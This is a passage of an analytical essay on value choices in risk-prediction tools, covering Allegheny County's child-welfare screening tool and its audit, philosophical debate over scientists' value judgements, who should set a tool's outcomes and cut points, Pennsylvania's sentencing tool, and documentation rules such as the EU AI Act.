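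The developers couldn't predict harm directly because deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, according to Allegheny County's report on Version 1. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a call. Official findings of maltreatment meant little for neglect calls. The developers therefore chose two proxy outcomes, both measured over two years: placement in foster care for children whose cases staff investigated, and another call about the child for those whose cases staff didn't investigate. Staff saw the higher of the two scores.

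Version 2, which replaced it in late 2018, predicts only removal from home by court order. Allegheny County gives several reasons for dropping repeat calls. A child in a custody dispute could get a high score because relatives kept calling. Calls are also the stage at which Black children are most over-represented, so a model that predicts calls tends to score them higher. And when the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-call model added nothing to the model that predicts removal.

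Removal is still a decision by officials, so it can have label bias. The developers addressed this concern with more hospital records. For Version 2, they found that children on high-risk calls had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury, compared with other children who were the subject of calls. They also checked cancer, which the score should not predict. Across all children, the link with cancer was weak enough to be due to chance, and they concluded that the tool was picking out only abuse-related injuries.

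Their own results by race do not fit that conclusion well. Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio was 1.60 for abusive injury and 1.68 for cancer, and the range of error for cancer excluded 1. Among Black children, the odds ratio for abusive injury was 1.23. The cancer result could be due to chance, since the developers made many comparisons, or high-scoring families may use that hospital more. Either way, the hospital records are moderate evidence that the score is related to harm, and weaker evidence for Black children than for others.

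In a 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal. The county's current web page refers only to harm. Harm and removal overlap, but a child can suffer harm that no court hears about, and a judge can remove a child who would have been safe at home. Someone who knows only the word "harm" has no reason to ask how judges and caseworkers affect the outcome.

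### From 800 variables to 112

For Version 1, the developers started with more than 800 variables and calculated each one's t-ratio, which is its weight divided by its standard error. They dropped variables with a ratio below 1.6, then refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept the variables with a ratio above 2.2. These limits correspond to p-values of about 0.11 and 0.03. In footnotes, they called both limits "rather arbitrary" and said they had tried higher and lower ones. The final list had 112 variables, including food assistance, mental health records and time in juvenile probation.

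The developers deserve credit for publishing the footnotes. But they didn't publish the results at the other limits, so nobody outside the project can see which variables a stricter limit would have removed or how many families it would have moved.

The developers published a full test of one variable, race. The AUC for placement was 0.765 with race in the model and 0.760 without it. Both versions put 49% of the cases involving a death or near-death in the group that staff had to investigate unless a supervisor objected. With race in the model, 56% of the calls in that group involved Black children, compared with 51% without it. The developers recommended leaving race out, which the county did, but warned that other variables, such as criminal records, would still carry some of the same information.

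Version 2 used LASSO, which kept 126 of 451 variables. Its AUC was 0.760, compared with 0.763 for a random forest and 0.758 for boosting. The county chose LASSO partly because a simple list of weights is easier to check and maintain.

The Version 2 report also corrects a mistake in the earlier tests. The developers had sometimes put one child in the data used to fit the model and that child's brother or sister in the data used to test it. Siblings share a history and often an outcome, so the fitting data in effect contained some of the test outcomes, and the reported AUC for Version 1 was too high. In 2017 the developers had also reported an AUC of 0.88 for a random forest, far above the regression's 0.77. The same method scored 0.763 once they kept families together, although the data had changed in other ways too. A reviewer who retrains a tool should therefore check that no family, and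 no defendant with several cases, appears in both the fitting data and the test data.

### The audit's retraining tests

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights, published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool. The county had given them the model's weights, three months of records from early 2021, and data on calls from 2010 to 2014 that were very similar to the developers' own. They could therefore repeat the developers' procedure with some variables left out.

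| Variables in the model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.739 |
| Without juvenile probation | 0.737 |
| Without "ever-in" variables | 0.737 |

The "ever-in" variables record whether someone has ever been in a given system, such as the county jail. Leaving out behavioural health records, or all three sets together, also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. The result for all three sets is the most informative, because it rules out the possibility that leaving out one set made little difference only because the other two supplied the same information.

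The loss is two pairs of children in every 1,000. A difference this small is meaningful only when both models score the same children. Published AUCs for the tool vary much more than this across versions and test data. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a similar tool elsewhere, cites an internal county figure of 0.72.

The variables matter more for the families who have the records. Juvenile probation appeared in 27% of calls about households with a Black member and 9% of calls about other households. Removing those variables cut the share of affected families that the tool labels high risk by more than 10%. The audit also found people in the data who matched on every variable except whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. Those with the record scored up to three points higher, which can move a child from 15 to 18, where the high-risk label begins.

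Behavioural health records raise a further problem because they can reveal a disability. They come from public services, so a parent who sees a private therapist does not appear in them, while a parent who uses a public clinic may get a higher score for seeking help. The audited version had only three behavioural health variables, but Version 1 included particular diagnoses, as does the later version that the audit calls Version 3.

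The results make it hard to defend these variables on grounds of accuracy, although AUC is a weak guide to how well a tool performs at the highest scores, on which the county mainly acts. A county that wanted to keep juvenile probation could count how many of the children who were later removed would have lost the high-risk label without it. If many would have, dropping the variable would be a real loss, and the AUC difference of 0.002 would not be enough to decide the question.

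### Records that never expire

A parent who spent a night in the county jail 15 years ago still has an "ever-in" record, whatever the charge and even if they were not convicted. The family cannot remove it. In the audit's data, this variable affected 65% of calls about Black households and 40% of calls about others.

The usual argument for such a variable is that the distant past still helps predict risk. The retraining test suggests that it adds very little once the model includes the recent past. Version 2 also had variables for time in jail during the past year or three years, whose values fall as the family's circumstances improve. The county could have kept those and dropped "ever", which would have lowered the AUC by about 0.002.

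Dropping the "ever-in" variables, however, would have reduced racial disparities only slightly. On calls involving five or more children, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the "ever-in" variables, that gap of 17.4 percentage points would have narrowed only to 15.6. The better argument for dropping them is that a family's record should not count against it indefinitely.

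### One score for the whole household

The model scores each child, but staff see only one result for the household, based on the highest score. The audit gives the example of three siblings aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, but the family is rated "high risk" because of the eldest child's score.

This rule makes high scores more common among families than among individual children. The developers set the scale so that each score covers 5% of children, which puts 15% of them at 18 or above. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with two children would have a 28% chance of at least one score that high, and a family with three would have a 39% chance. The real increase is smaller because siblings share much of their history, but about 24% of calls got the high-risk label in the county's own test.

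The audit found that 33% of Black households and 20% of other households would have been high risk under the household rule. For children's individual scores, Black and other families had similar shares at every score except 1 and 20. Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size, so larger families do not explain the gap.

It is sensible to look at the whole household, because an investigator visits a home and county staff must assess every child in it. The Version 1 report adds that the choice of which child to record as the victim is "somewhat arbitrary", so scoring only that child would be no better. But if the decision concerns a household, the developers could have predicted whether any child in it would be removed, and ranked households on that basis. A score of 20 would then mean the top 5% of households. The county could also show staff every child's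 score, as the tool in *Better Together?* does, although that tool displays the highest score most prominently.

The developers also mostly tested the model on individual children, which is not how staff use it. The audit compared six ways of combining scores and outcomes, which amounts to a small multiverse analysis of testing methods. The tool often looked best when tested the county's way. Testing it in a way closer to actual use sometimes produced a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial differences.

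The ACLU acknowledges that most of its analysis covers one version of the tool, which it calls 2.1, and that its data differed slightly from the developers' own. It asked Allegheny County for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication, although the county had published replies to earlier critics. The ACLU also declines to say whether the tool is "fair" or what error rate would be acceptable, because the tool may influence the removals it is supposed to predict. In its conclusion, however, it questions whether agencies should use such tools at all.

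### The county's defence

Before the first version went into use, the county commissioned an ethical review from two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. They found the tool ethically appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. They argued that staff have to decide which families to investigate anyway, and should use the most accurate measure available because false positives and false negatives both hurt children.

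The evidence that the tool beats simpler methods is fairly good. According to the 2024 paper, staff without the tool investigated almost half of the lowest-risk calls and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The Version 1 report also compares the model with a rule that flags any call involving someone with at least two calls in the past year. The rule flagged 21% of calls, and 15% of those led to a foster placement within two years. When the model flagged the same number of calls, 27% of them led to a placement. These comparisons use placement as the measure of risk, so they favour a model that was built to predict placement.

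Accuracy does not decide between two versions of the tool, and the county has not treated it as decisive. The county left out race, which had raised the AUC by 0.005, and chose LASSO over a random forest that scored 0.004 higher because LASSO was easier to maintain. Both differences were small enough to be chance, and both decisions were reasonable. But after making them, the county can't easily argue that a gain of 0.002 obliges it to score a teenager's time on probation.

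The county also commissioned two evaluations of what happened after the tool came into use. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, judged accuracy by whether investigations led to further action and whether families that staff had screened out stayed out of the system for two months. These criteria also measure the agency's response more than the child's safety.

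The second evaluation compared calls from 2015 and 2016 with calls from October 2019 to March 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), reports that investigations became less common for low-risk children and more common for high-risk ones. It also reports that the gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% for investigations and by 100% for removals, but it does not mark either reduction as statistically significant. Other policies changed during those years, and the later period includes the start of the pandemic.

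*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. They studied 79,725 calls, made between 2010 and September 2019, that staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points.

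For removals, the researchers also used a comparison group of calls that staff must always investigate, because the tool could not affect those decisions. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, which is significant only at the looser 10% level. The county's 2024 paper reports a 73% reduction, a figure from a 2023 draft of the same study.

They also looked for missed cases, meaning calls that staff screened out but that were followed by a foster care placement within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of calls about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of calls about Black children. Investigations that ended without a removal also became slightly less common for both groups. These results make it unlikely that the county narrowed the racial gap simply by neglecting Black children, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

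The study and the audit reach seemingly contradictory results because they make different comparisons. The audit compares Black households with other households under the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the county with and without the tool. Before the tool, staff investigated calls about Black children more often even when the score and the circumstances of the call were similar. A tool that gives Black households higher scores can still narrow the racial gap if it leads staff to treat households with the same score more equally.

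The study is good evidence that the tool was better than what came before it, at least on this measure. It does not show that the county needed juvenile probation, "ever-in" records or the household rule to get that result. Testing that would require comparing the current tool with a version that lacks them, and the audit's small differences in AUC suggest that version might do about as well.

### How far staff follow the score

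The county also points out that staff make the final decision. Currently, a household gets the high-risk label if any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The software then selects "investigate", but a supervisor can override that choice. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the software selects "screen out". Investigators never see the score, so it can't directly affect their judgement of the family or a decision to seek a child's removal.

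Staff do use this discretion. The county's 2024 paper cites research in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default investigations. During the first year, a fault made the tool display some wrong scores, and staff's decisions matched the correct scores, which they couldn't see, more closely than the wrong ones. But the paper also reports that some staff felt pressured to agree with the tool and didn't know which data it used. That makes it hard for them to notice when a high score comes mostly from an old jail record.

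In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced racial gaps mainly among high-risk calls, where the software selects an investigation by default. A design choice that moves a child's score from 8 to 11 may therefore change nothing, while one that moves it from 15 to 18 can lead to an investigation. A reviewer should count the second kind of change separately.

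Rittenhouse and colleagues describe Version 3 as the most recent, and the county's web page lists no later one. They date it from July 2019, but the audit describes it as the successor to a model still in use in July 2021, so the two sources may number the versions differently. The ACLU had the weights for what it calls Version 3 but not the data behind them, so it could not retrain that model. The county could retrain it, and could publish the same comparison for behavioural health diagnoses that it published for race.

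## Who should make the value choices, and how to record them

A retraining test can show that dropping age would change 70 defendants' labels, but someone still has to decide whether the county should drop it. Many developers would prefer to leave that decision to others, because they see their job as estimating the chance of an event and officials' job as deciding what to do about it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this kind of neutrality is possible.

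### Can a developer just report the chances?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

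Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. Any single verdict from the scientist would then be either too loose for the children or too strict for the monkeys. The scientist should instead give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide.

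Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a chance of 40% has accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 40%, which could also be a mistake. Suppose the county based Dana's 40% only on the ten people in its test who had her total, four of whom missed a hearing. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The developer must decide whether ten people are enough to justify printing a number. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he thought this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, later revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that practical pressures force them to make value judgements.

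A more damaging objection to Jeffrey is that scientists must make judgements about error before they have a probability to report. A pathologist who studies whether a chemical causes cancer in rats must decide whether a borderline slide shows a tumour. A false positive could lead to needless regulation and a missed tumour to illness, and the final probability depends on how the pathologist classifies such slides. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this line of argument to tools that predict reoffending, because designing them requires trade-offs that reflect values.

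A defender of neutrality could accept that this happens and still say that developers should aim only to describe the world and leave officials to weigh the harms openly afterwards. Developers can do that more fully for some choices than for others.

### Where neutrality works and where it fails

Jeffrey's advice works well for **cut points**. A judge deciding whether to jail Dana and a clerk deciding whether to phone her are in the same position as the doctor and the vet. A 40% chance of a missed hearing could justify a phone call but not jail, so one "high risk" label can't serve both. The developer can report the chance, and each official can compare it with a threshold based on how bad each of the two errors would be. Somebody still has to set the thresholds, because each decision is yes or no, but it doesn't have to be the developer.

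The advice partly works for **variables**. Jeffrey meant a probability given the available evidence, and the law may forbid an agency to use some of the evidence it has. In the earlier example, a man's chance of rearrest is 40% if the tool uses his sex and 36% if it doesn't. Both figures are correct, and a developer can report both. But a developer can't report a chance for every combination of variables, so somebody has to shorten the list. Automatic selection does this by using a threshold to accept or reject the hypothesis that each variable helps. Rudner quotes an admission in a statistics textbook that the customary thresholds have no rigid theoretical justification. Allegheny County's developers admitted much the same about their own thresholds.

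**Missing data** are harder. The county's 200 people with no conviction records got a chance of 20%, 25%, 30% or 40%, depending on how the developer treated the blank. The developer could report the whole range, but a judge who would act at 33% can't tell from "20% to 40%" whether to act. To narrow the range, the developer has to assume something about records that nobody in the county has seen. This is partly a factual question, and a call to the neighbouring court could answer it. Until someone makes the call, the developer has to choose whether to risk overstating or understating these people's chances, which is the kind of decision Rudner described. A judge can't easily undo that choice, because the fitted weights depend on it.

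A developer cannot be neutral about the **outcome**, because a probability has to be the probability of something. The models that Obermeyer's team built to predict cost and illness selected very different patients, yet a developer could have honestly reported the probabilities from either one. A developer can predict several outcomes, as the PSA's developers did, but only events that somebody decided to record.

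The philosophers Rudner was arguing against held that choosing which question to study comes before science begins, so a scientist who makes that choice is not acting as a scientist. If they were right, a developer's statistical expertise gives them no special authority to choose the outcome, and someone else should choose it.

### Who might decide

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
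| Developer | Knows how each option changes the scores | Has reasons to prefer data that are cheap and plentiful |
| Agency that uses the tool | Knows what it can do for people and how many places it has | May accept the seller's settings or suit its own workload |
| Legislature | Has an electoral mandate and can bind everyone else | Seldom returns to the details |
| Sentencing commission | Has staff, data and time for hearings | Must carry out the legislature's instructions |
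| Court | Can forbid a use of the tool | Rules after the tool is in use, on the evidence in one case |
| People the tool scores | Know what a wrong score does to a life | May disagree with one another and usually have no vote |

The developer's incentives are a practical problem even when everyone acts in good faith. Eaglin reports that the team behind Ohio's tool chose arrests as the outcome because the data were easy to get and the deadline was short. Those are good reasons for a research project, but they have nothing to do with whether a judge should punish someone for the risk of an arrest.

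Courts can exclude a variable or require a warning, but they are badly placed to choose among five ways of handling a missing value. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin judges had to rule on COMPAS without agreement about how it used sex, and one of them wrote that the court's lack of understanding of the tool was a significant problem.

The people a tool scores may be able to make technical choices, though agencies often assume they can't. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) showed a credit-rating model to 18 people with no AI training and helped them turn their own ideas of fairness into measures that a computer could calculate. One participant chose to measure the share of good borrowers the model approved among foreign workers who had been late with payments in the past. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes, and participants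 had a lot of help, including from researchers who wrote code on the spot for ideas the software couldn't handle. The study shows that ordinary people can specify what they want measured, but an agency would still have to decide what to do when they specify different things.

No single body in the table is suited to every choice. A legislature can sensibly decide what a tool is for, how serious an event must be to count, and which variables the tool may not use, but it shouldn't spend its time on the penalty in a LASSO model. The tests in the previous section can help divide the work. The developer can make and report a choice that moves hardly anyone across a cut point, but an official who answers to the public should approve any choice that moves many people, or moves one group much more than another.

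### When buying a tool changes policy

Most American states do not build their own sentencing tools. According to Eaglin, legislatures often require or encourage judges to consider a risk score without naming the tool. In some states the corrections department has in effect chosen the tool, because courts use whatever the department already has.

A state can undercut its own sentencing law by buying a risk assessment tool. Minnesota does not let judges consider offences that never led to a conviction when they decide a sentence. Yet when Eaglin wrote in 2017, supervision agencies there were making sentencing recommendations using the LSI-R, which counts past arrests. Those recommendations therefore relied partly on information that the rule excluded.

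A federal agency generally has to publish a draft of a rule, consider public comments and give its reasons, but it can buy software through an ordinary contract. The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that an agency can therefore make policy without the procedure that policymaking requires, because the software's settings determine matters that a rule would otherwise have settled. They want agencies to deliberate about those settings and justify them. Their argument is persuasive for the outcome and the cut points, which work like rules. But requiring this for every setting would create so much paperwork that the important choices would be hard to find.

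Contracts can also stop the public from finding out what an agency has bought. In 2015 the journalism professor Nicholas Diakopoulos asked all fifty states for documents about the risk tools used in criminal justice. Nine states refused because a private company owned the information, and Kentucky refused because its contract with a nonprofit organisation prevented disclosure.

As a first step, Eaglin would have a state announce what the tool is for before buying it, because the purpose affects which tool is suitable. A tool meant for rehabilitation should identify problems that local programmes can address. Officials shouldn't promote a tool as a way to empty prisons if the aim is to keep dangerous people locked up. Eaglin would also forbid an agency to use a tool for a purpose other than the one it was built for.

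Developers would then have to disclose where their data came from and which variables they used, though not necessarily the full formula. Eaglin doubts that publishing raw data would help much by itself, since a judge or defendant could understand little of it. They need to know how many of the people labelled "high risk" go on to offend, and how the labels vary by race and income. Eaglin suggests that lawmakers require a published study of these effects as a condition of adopting a tool.

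Eaglin argues that government agencies should always set the cut points and publish their reasons before they adopt a tool, and that developers should stop supplying defaults. The company behind COMPAS offers default cut points that divide a sample into ten groups of roughly equal size, and an agency can change these defaults or simply accept them. Eaglin also suggests public comment periods, or hearings followed by a vote, for choosing a tool or particular variables.

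Eaglin admits that all this would slow development and might make tools less accurate on the developers' own measures, but argues that courts managed for a long time without such tools. But those courts relied on judges' guesses, and the evidence from Allegheny County suggests that a flawed tool can still be better than the process it replaces. Delay is easier to defend for a sentencing tool that could lengthen prison terms than for one used to decide who gets a reminder.

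### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

Pennsylvania did much of what Eaglin recommends. In 2010 the legislature told the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk assessment tool for judges. The commission published its work in stages and asked for comments. Its researchers had found that a defendant's county strongly predicted reoffending and recommended keeping it in the tool, but the commission dropped it after public criticism. Citizens set up a task force to follow the project.

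*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that the commission received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, nearly all of them hostile. Critics argued that arrests partly reflect racial profiling by the police, and the commission changed the outcome from rearrest to reconviction within three years of release. It also stopped showing judges the score. In 2019, outside reviewers from Carnegie Mellon University recommended further changes. The commission followed their advice to raise the cut point for "high risk" and leave out a scale for violent crime, but not to remove gender and discard the high-risk category.

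The tool came into use in July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and past convictions, to a maximum of 18. The judge's sentencing form shows the same words, "Additional Information", whether the total is low (the safest defendants) or high (the riskiest), and shows "NA" if the total is in the middle. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a report on the defendant's background, which might show that a sentence other than prison would be suitable.

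Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties and found that almost all of them ignored the tool. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Several didn't know where on the form to find its recommendation.

The main reason was that the judges did not find the tool helpful. They had settled habits about ordering background reports, and none wanted to change. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some hardly ever. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep that person in jail longer.

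Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed only 15, a small sample, and discloses having supported campaigns against such technology. But judges who agree to an interview about a risk tool are probably more interested in it than most, and the commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

In response to public comments, the commission changed the outcome, removed a variable and took the score off the form. One organiser who had opposed the tool said that the final version would be "considerably less damaging". But the commission could consult only on how to build the tool, because the legislature had already decided that there would be one. Commission staff told Pruss that the project had never had public support and that they had to finish it anyway. Each change answered an objection, but together the changes left judges with little reason to look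 at the tool's result.

Consultation also failed to fix some practical problems. Probation officers had warned that more reports would mean more work, and the state gave them no extra staff or money. More than half of the judges wanted other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending, which a prediction of reconviction can't provide. The pandemic disrupted the training, so nobody knows how much more often judges would have used the tool in an ordinary year.

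Pruss concludes that such tools use scarce resources without any demonstrated benefit, and sees this as a reason to abolish them. One unused tool is too little evidence for so general a conclusion, but it is a reason to ask the people who will receive a score, before anyone builds the model, what they would do differently because of it. It is also a reason to consult the public while not building the tool is still an option.

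### What the law makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to record value choices. Article 10, which covers the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, requires developers to have procedures for managing their design choices, stating their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and identifying gaps in the data. A developer who uses arrests as a measure of crime would have to state that assumption. The Act also requires technical documentation that explains the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and any trade-offs.

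These duties have not yet taken effect. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as law enforcement, welfare benefits and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have longer for systems they already use, so the Dutch probation service has until 2030 for OxRec. The technical documentation is for regulators, and developers do not have to publish it. A checklist whose items and points people chose entirely by hand may fall outside the Act, although it contains just as many value judgements.

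Legal duties in the United States vary by state and sector. Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opens the documents and data behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, lets defendants see how a court calculated their scores, and prevents developers from using trade secrecy to withhold this material in a criminal case. A California law from the same year requires pretrial agencies to publish a tool's items and weights and have the tool tested at least every three years. In consumer credit, federal rules entitle rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision.

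These rules would help Dana's lawyer check her score, but would be less useful for finding out why the county chose the tool's outcome or its cut point. Idaho's law lets people inspect existing documents, but the developer may never have written down the options it rejected. A rejected borrower may learn that a short credit history lowered the score, but not why the lender decided to count it.

### A decision record

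Rudner thought that scientists who admit to making value judgements can still be objective, and proposed that they become more so by being precise about which judgements they make and which others they might have made. A developer can do this by writing one page about each important choice when making it, and publishing the pages with the tool. The county might record its decision about age as follows.

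| Entry | Decision on age |
| --- | --- |
| Choice | Whether being under 23 should add a point to the bail checklist |
| Options considered | (1) Keep the item. (2) Replace it with "moved house in the past year". (3) Drop it and refit the weights. |
| Decision and reason | Option 3. Overall accuracy is the same with and without age, and dropping it spreads needless flags evenly between the two groups. Option 2 was about as accurate, but 80% of group B and only 20% of group A had moved, so the item would partly stand in for group membership. |
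| Who approved it | The county board, by five votes to two, after a public hearing. The developer and the chief judge gave evidence but had no vote. The two members who disagreed expected age to improve predictions in a larger sample. |
| Measured effect | Tested on 1,000 people, 500 from each group. AUC is 0.78 with age and 0.78 without. Both versions flag 200 people, 120 of them wrongly. Without age, 35 people join the high-risk list and 35 leave it. Wrong flags rise from 40 to 60 in group A and fall from 80 to 60 in group B. |
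| Review date | Twelve months after launch, or sooner if the groups' false positive rates differ by more than 5 percentage points |

The entry for the measured effect should identify who loses, as this one does for group A. Recording the dissent gives the next reviewer something specific to test. The review date needs either a named official to enforce it or a legal duty, like the yearly review Congress required for PATTERN.

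Under this decision, Dana's label depends on whether the neighbouring county has a conviction on file for her, so the county's treatment of blank records needs its own page.
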